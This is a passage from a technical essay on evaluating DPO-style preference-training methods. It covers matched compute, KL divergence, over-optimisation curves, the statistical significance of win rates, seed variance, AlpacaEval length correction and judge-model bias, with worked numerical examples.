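A longer baseline therefore needs its own search over the learning rate and β. Fifteen two-epoch runs would use 15 × 16*N* = 240*N* of compute, the same as the two searches behind Pre-DPO.

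The comparison should also allow early stopping for the baseline. Extra training can make a model worse, as the Llama Instruct model's lower LC win rate after its second epoch suggests. Matched compute is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the baseline's training than as a required amount.

### The cost of making the pairs

In the Instruct setup, the training pairs have a cost of their own. Pan and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt and scored them all with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model. Assume every response has 500 tokens and ignore the prompt. The approximate cost per prompt, in trillions of operations, is then:

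| Step | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling six responses | 18 | 42 |
| Scoring them with ArmoRM | 48 | 48 |
| One epoch of DPO on the resulting pair | 24 | 56 |
| Both rounds of Pre-DPO with a DPO guide | 48 | 112 |

For the 3B model, making the pair takes 66 trillion operations, 2.75 times as many as an epoch of DPO and more than both rounds of Pre-DPO. For the 7B model, it takes 1.6 times as many as the epoch. The gap in GPU-hours is probably wider, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle.

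This compute doesn't bias the comparison between DPO and Pre-DPO, which train on the same pairs, but it matters when a method samples its own data and its baseline doesn't. For example, generating DICE's 16 responses per prompt takes twice as many operations as an epoch of DPO on the pair chosen from them, not counting the compute for scoring. Reporting only training time would leave out most of DICE's compute.

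### KL divergence as a measure of distance

Compute measures what went into a run. To measure how far the run moved the model, researchers use the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{start}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To measure distance from the starting model, researchers sample responses from the trained model, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. The result is zero if training changed nothing. A value of 20 on 400-token responses means an average difference of 0.05 per token, so the trained model typically makes each token it writes about 5% more likely than the starting model would.

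Comparing methods at equal divergence from the starting model helps researchers avoid crediting a method's loss for a gain that came from a smaller β. Suppose method A scores 25% at a divergence of 40 and method B scores 20% at a divergence of 10. A may have the better loss, or B's β may have been too large. If researchers train each method at many values of β and plot score against divergence, they can see which method scores higher at the same divergence.

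KL values from different papers are rarely comparable. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL divergence on responses generated by the trained models, while Meng and colleagues measured it on chosen responses from a held-out set, which the trained model didn't write.

### Over-optimisation

Moving further from the starting model helps only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in classical reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising a language model too hard against the second model can lower its score from the gold model, which is called over-optimisation.

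In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can still be overoptimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

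With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. When β allowed a lot of movement, models generally did best after only a quarter of an epoch, and further training made them worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better.

IPO showed the least decline, and little or none at 6.9B. It also reached lower divergences than DPO at the same β, but that is expected from its fixed target gap. The curves of win rate against divergence are therefore better evidence for IPO than the comparison at equal β.

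Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula from Gao and colleagues' work:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

*R* peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If *a*/*b* were 3, for example, the best KL divergence would be about 55, and doubling it would lower *R* by only 8%. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in *R* more strongly than they support this particular equation.

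They blame the decline on the preference pairs covering so little of the space of possible responses. Take a prompt with three possible responses, where one label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no label mentions C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. A model that gives A and B 49.5% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C. The data provides no reason to prefer the first model, even if C is nonsense.

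For DPO and SLiC, training loss and implicit reward accuracy had little relation to win rate, so researchers need a separate set of prompts to decide when to stop training. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's DPO loss changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. The penalised model did worse than the ordinary one where the constraint on divergence was weak, and the penalty may have made over-optimisation worse. Researchers who use a length penalty therefore still need to compare methods across a range of divergences.

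These experiments used small, old models and mostly one task, although Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

### Later curves for eight losses

The 2026 comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues includes curves of this kind for all eight of its losses. For each β, they kept the learning rate with the best score, and in some settings they added extreme values of β to extend the curves. On Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise losses reached higher LC win rates than pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On Llama 3.2 3B, the curves didn't clearly separate the two groups for either chat or summaries. The curves therefore support pairwise losses less strongly than the best scores alone do.

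They also plotted every run's score against its learning rate divided by β, a rough indicator of how hard the run pushed the model. Runs with a reference model in the loss generally lost less quality at unfavourable ratios, but their best scores were no higher. This suggests that a reference model makes tuning easier but doesn't improve the best achievable score. A comparison that tests only a few settings could make it look as though it does.

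### What equal divergence can't settle

Some methods can't reach every level of divergence from the starting model. With a large β, DPO barely moves the model, because a tiny change in the log-ratios is enough to make the loss small. This isn't true of SimPO or ORPO. In the invented pair from earlier, the starting model gave the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.28 per token and the rejected one −0.93. SimPO has to close that gap of 0.35 before it ranks the pair correctly, whatever β is. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the odds-ratio losses don't start near zero divergence at high β. Researchers can compare such methods with DPO only where the curves overlap.

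SimPO's loss doesn't penalise divergence from the starting model, so judging SimPO by divergence tests it on something it wasn't designed to control. Meng and colleagues still found its divergence reasonably small, and a larger β reduced it, though less sharply than in DPO. They saw no collapse with proper tuning but warn that a SimPO model could, in principle, reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

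A low divergence isn't a goal in itself either. On Mistral Base, a smaller β raised both the divergence and the LC win rate. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to a weak starting model has little benefit. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so a model that writes 20% more tokens with the same divergence per token has a 20% higher total.

Plotting score against KL divergence from the starting model is most useful for testing a specific explanation, such as the possibility that Pre-DPO gains from its looser tie to that model. Pan and colleagues report no KL values, so readers can't tell how much further Pre-DPO moved the model. They had already trained DPO at seven values of β, so measuring each model's divergence would give a full curve for DPO without any new training. If Pre-DPO's score lay on that curve, extra distance would be enough to explain its gain. If it lay clearly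 above, the guiding reference model must have contributed something that a smaller β doesn't.

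## Measurement: sampling error, repeated runs and the judge model

Matching two methods' data, tuning and compute helps only if the benchmark can detect the difference that remains. Pre-DPO's average gain of 2.5 points in LC win rate corresponds to about 20 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, and its average gain on Arena-Hard corresponds to 13 of 500 prompts. A different set of prompts, a second training run or another judge model could each shift a score by that much.

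### The standard error of a win rate

A win rate's standard error estimates how much the score would vary if researchers drew new prompts of the same kind and generated new answers. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. For trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points on the LC win rate and 1.2 to 1.3 on the raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for their better models extend about 1.9 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 1.0.

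Suppose a baseline scores 25.0% and a new method 27.5%, each with a standard error of 0.83. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.83^2} \approx 1.17$$

The gain of 2.5 points is then 2.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time, so the gain narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold.

The 0.83 figure is probably too small, though. For several of the trained Mistral models, the same results include LC errors of 0.06 to 0.15 points alongside raw errors of 1.2 to 1.3. If the verdict on a single prompt varies as much as the raw errors imply, reducing the LC error to 0.06 would take several hundred thousand prompts.

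A likely cause is that the LC win rate averages a regression's predictions rather than the judge's verdicts. If the prompt has little effect in the regression fitted to a particular model, the predictions are nearly the same for every prompt. A standard error calculated from their spread would then be close to zero, even though the regression's coefficients are uncertain. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it is a reason to use the raw win rate's standard error as a cautious substitute. If that error is 1.26 points for each model, the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.78 points, and a 2.5-point gain is 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 16% of the time.

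Arena-Hard is no more precise. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.0 point, Pre-DPO's average gain of 2.6 points on Arena-Hard would be about 1.8 standard errors in a single comparison. Standard errors also grow as win rates approach 50%, where they are about a quarter larger than at 20%, and several of Pan and colleagues' Qwen models score near 50%.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

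These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both models answer the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the sampling error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test accounts for this by subtracting the baseline's result from the new method's on each prompt and averaging the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

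The arithmetic is simplest if every verdict is a plain win or loss. Only the prompts on which the two models get different verdicts then affect the comparison. A 2.5-point gain means that the new method wins about 20 more of them than the baseline does:

| Prompts with different verdicts | Won only by the new method / only by the baseline | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 / 15 | 2.8 |
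| 100 | 60 / 40 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 110 / 90 | 1.4 |
| 310 | 165 / 145 | 1.1 |

The last row is roughly what to expect from two unrelated models with win rates of 25.0% and 27.5%. Two models trained from the same starting point on the same pairs should agree more often, so whether the same gain is clear of sampling error depends on how similar their answers are. Checking this requires the verdict on each prompt as well as the published win rates, and researchers could release those verdicts without any extra evaluation.

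Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. In the 2026 comparison, SimPO scored 21.5% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.0%, with intervals of about ±1.9 points. Those intervals would separate only at a gap of 3.8 points, but a gap of 2.7 would be significant at the 5% level even without pairing the two models' results by prompt. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points falls just short of the 2.7 needed.

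### How clear the published gains are

Meng and colleagues published error estimates for every method in their 2024 comparison. Treating the errors as independent, SimPO's lead over DPO looks like this:

| Setting | Raw win rate: lead in points (standard errors) | Arena-Hard: lead in points (standard errors) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge: DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.3 (5.3) | 6.2 (6.6) | 7.3 / 7.3 |
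| Mistral Instruct | 9.9 (5.2) | 4.7 (3.8) | 7.6 / 7.6 |
| Llama 3 Base | 4.8 (2.9) | 7.5 (5.3) | 7.7 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.6 (1.3) | 1.2 (0.8) | 8.0 / 8.0 |

Sampling error can't explain SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in the first three settings, but it could explain the lead on Llama 3 Instruct. MT-Bench shows no difference, but it generally separates methods poorly.

A lead of several standard errors can still come from an unfair comparison. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a wider hyperparameter search, SimPO's 6.4-point lead in LC win rate on Mistral nearly disappeared. The standard error only indicates whether the same two trained models would keep their order on other prompts, not whether the baseline was properly tuned.

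None of the eight Pre-DPO comparisons is convincing on its own, but together they make it very unlikely that the average gain on this benchmark is pure chance. The gains in LC win rate have a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the average gain would be 1.5 to 3.6 points. This interval accounts for randomness from training as well as from the prompts, because both affect the spread between the gains. However, the comparisons share prompts and each setting contributes two of them, so the true interval is somewhat wider. The gain in any one setting remains uncertain by at least a couple of points.

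### Repeated training runs

Training the same method twice on the same data produces two different models, because the random seed changes the order of the pairs, among other things. A standard error calculated from one trained model doesn't include this variation. In the runs on random halves of UltraFeedback, plain DPO's scores differed by 2.3 points, which gives some indication of how large such variation can be.

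Different kinds of repetition measure different sources of error:

| What researchers repeat | What varies between the results |
|---|---|
| The judging, on stored answers | The judge's randomness |
| The whole evaluation of one trained model | The judge's randomness and the sampled answers |
| Training and evaluation, with a new seed | All of the above and the trained model |
| None of these, but the prompts are new | The choice of prompts and the sampled answers |

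Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run per method, this variation alone gives the difference between two methods a standard error of 1.4 points. With three runs per method, the standard error falls to 0.8, and with five, to 0.6. More runs don't reduce the error that comes from using the same 805 prompts every time.

ComPO, a method meant for ambiguous preference pairs, shows how much the reporting of repeated runs matters. It first trains a model with DPO, leaving out pairs whose two responses have nearly equal log-probability under the reference model. It then takes 100 of the omitted pairs and makes small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer. It estimates an update direction for those weights from the changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

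Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, ran the method five times in each setting (this is a different group from the one behind DICE). Their main table gives the best of the five runs, and an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation:

| Setting | DPO, LC (%) | ComPO, best of five, LC (%) | ComPO, mean of five, LC (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 9.7 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
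| Mistral Instruct | 24.1 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 Base | 4.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 32.6 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 1.0 |

ComPO's best runs beat DPO by 2.1 points on average, but its mean across runs beats DPO by only 1.1, so about half of the 2.1-point gain comes from picking the best of five runs. On Arena-Hard, the best runs match or beat DPO in three of the four settings, while the means beat it in only one, by 0.1 points.

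DPO, the baseline, has one score per setting and no standard deviation. If its scores vary as much as ComPO's, ComPO's mean lead is about 3 standard errors on Mistral Base and between 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors in the other three settings. Running DPO five times would measure its variation directly.

Chen and colleagues don't say outright whether the five runs were training runs or only repeated evaluations, but their wording suggests training runs. In another experiment, they use "trial" for a training run and attribute the differences between trials to different random changes to the weights. They also present the five runs as evidence that the method uses ambiguous pairs robustly, which repeated evaluations of one model couldn't show.

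Even on that reading, the repetition seems to cover only the last stage. The table gives a single score for the DPO model from which ComPO starts, so all five runs probably began from the same model. The standard deviations would then measure only the variation from 100 updates to one layer and exclude the variation from DPO training. The *WPO* experiments are a better example to follow because they used five seeds for both DPO and the new method.

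### How the length correction works

The LC win rate depends on the regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which has three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model *m* and the baseline *b*. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between their two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The last term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which the benchmark's developers estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard.

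The LC win rate uses the predictions with Δ set to zero. For a hypothetical model, suppose the first and last terms add up to −1.1 and φ is 0.5. On a prompt where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.72) = 33%. Without the length term, it is σ(−1.1) = 25%.

The developers tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

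| Model | Concise: raw → LC win rate (%) | Standard: raw → LC win rate (%) | Verbose: raw → LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

The correction removes most of the effect of asking for detail, but doing so still raises Claude 2.1's LC win rate by 5.0 points and the older GPT-4's by 3.6, both more than Pre-DPO's average gain. Some of this increase may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can be better, but the regression cannot separate useful detail from padding.

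*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar gap for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to follow length limits. Changing only the limit stated in the prompt moved the LC win rate between 23% and 29%. A training method that happens to move a model towards the best length for this benchmark could therefore gain several points without improving the model in any other way. Pre-DPO changed average length by at most about 4%, so this effect probably explains little of its gains.

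Very short answers cause a different problem. The developers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness. Limiting the size of φ lowered the score to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate. Researchers should therefore report raw win rates and average lengths alongside LC win rates, as Meng and colleagues do.

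### Length on Arena-Hard

Meng and colleagues suggest that CPO sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard because the benchmark doesn't correct for length and CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average. Their detailed results support this explanation only weakly. CPO won in one of the four settings, Mistral Instruct, by 22.6% to 21.0%, a lead of about 1.1 standard errors that may be due to chance. In the other three settings, CPO's answers were 14% to 24% longer than SimPO's, but CPO lost by at least 5 points.

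Longer answers don't guarantee a higher score. Mistral Instruct trained with SimPO gave answers 26% longer without length normalisation than with it, but scored 16.3% instead of 21.0%.

Chen and colleagues also use length to explain a bad result. On Mistral Instruct, ComPO's best run scored 10.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with DPO's 14.4%, and its answers were 9% shorter. That difference in length seems small for a loss of more than a quarter of the score. A length-corrected Arena-Hard score would have tested the explanation directly.

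### The judge as a shared outside model

Length is the easiest of the judge's preferences to measure, but it is not the only one. When GPT-4 models both label the training data and judge the outputs, they probably also share preferences about things such as tone, layout and the use of lists.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem, in which judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself, a model it descended from or another member of the same family. People have also deliberately gamed benchmarks that use automatic judges.

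In a matched comparison, preferences that the judge shares with the training labels bias the result only if one method learns more of them than the other. The bias is probably smaller than between models trained on different data, but a new loss can easily change how closely a model fits its labels.

The developers of the LC win rate made a small check with three judges. Each compared several models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's:

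| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus (%) | Win rate of Mistral Large (%) | Win rate of GPT-4, June 2023 (%) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral Large preferred its own answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* concludes that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

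This is reassuring for models that are far apart, but the gaps varied widely between judges. Mistral Large led the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 7.7 with Claude and by 11.2 with Mistral Large itself. These changes are larger than most of the gains in papers on DPO variants. A difference of 2.5 points between two training methods could plausibly reverse under another judge.

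Researchers could measure how much of a new method's lead depends on preferences shared by the labeller and the judge. They would train both the new method and the baseline twice, once on GPT-4's labels and once on labels from an unrelated model, then score all four trained models with two judges unrelated to each other. If the new method leads only when the labeller and judge are related, it has mostly learned the judge's preferences. If it leads in all four combinations of labeller and judge, shared preferences are unlikely to explain the lead.

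### Changes of judge

Two versions of the same judge can give very different scores. Meng and colleagues scored their MT-Bench answers with both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On Mistral Instruct, GPT-4's average scores were 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's on a ten-point scale, depending on the method. That gap is larger than the difference between any two methods in that setting.

An undetected change of judge model would look like a large gain. On Mistral Instruct, ComPO's mean MT-Bench score is 7.66 and DPO's is 5.86, although ComPO uses only 100 pairs and scores lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. The standard deviation over ComPO's five runs is 0.03, so chance can't explain the difference. Meng and colleagues measured DPO in this setting at 7.6 with GPT-4 as the judge and 6.3 with GPT-4 Turbo, so a difference in judge versions could account for most of the gain. This is only a guess, because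 Chen and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge throughout, but both models' answers should be rescored together after a gain like this.

Rescoring old models with the original judge is becoming difficult. In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown in March 2026. Without that judge, researchers can't add a new method to the old results and have to score the baselines again with another one. This is much easier if the baselines' answers were stored, because researchers don't have to generate them again.

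Newer benchmarks have partly replaced AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's developers released a second version in 2025, with new prompts and newer judges, and WildBench uses difficult requests from real users. Researchers working on DPO variants have been slow to adopt them. The *LSC-DPO* paper of October 2026 still uses AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard prompts, though with a newer judge for Arena-Hard. A newer judge may be more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error from having only 500 or 805 prompts.

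### Checkable answers and human votes

Tests with known answers avoid the judge altogether. Meng and colleagues ran six of them, covering general knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Setting | GSM8K: start / DPO / SimPO (%) | Average of six tests: start / DPO / SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 | 57.3 / 59.2 / 59.3 |
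| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 | 65.5 / 65.9 / 65.6 |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 | 62.3 / 63.5 / 63.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 | 66.9 / 65.9 / 65.3 |

SimPO's advantage over DPO doesn't carry over to these tests. Their average scores differ by at most 0.6 points, and DPO's is higher in three of the four settings. On Llama 3 Base, where SimPO led by 3.8 points in LC win rate, it trails DPO by 7.1 points on GSM8K. That test has 1,319 problems, so the gap is nearly 4 standard errors.

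This doesn't refute SimPO's results on chat benchmarks, because UltraFeedback mostly teaches models to be helpful in conversation, and a method can be better at teaching that without improving their mathematics. A cleaner test is to train on preference pairs from a task with checkable answers and measure performance on the same task. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with mathematics, DPO scored about 1.3 points higher than SimPO.

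Chat benchmarks are meant to predict human preferences, which human votes measure more directly. Meng and colleagues entered their best SimPO model, built on Gemma-2-9B-it, in Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the starting model ranked 36th. People therefore also preferred the trained model, so the improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

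AlpacaEval 2 had made the model look much stronger than the human votes did. Its LC win rate was 72.4%, far above the 55.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version and the 40.5% of Claude 3 Opus, but human voters ranked 24 models above it. Human votes are also available only for the SimPO model and its starting model. Meng and colleagues trained a DPO version of the same Gemma model but report no Chatbot Arena rank for it, so human voters haven't tested SimPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.
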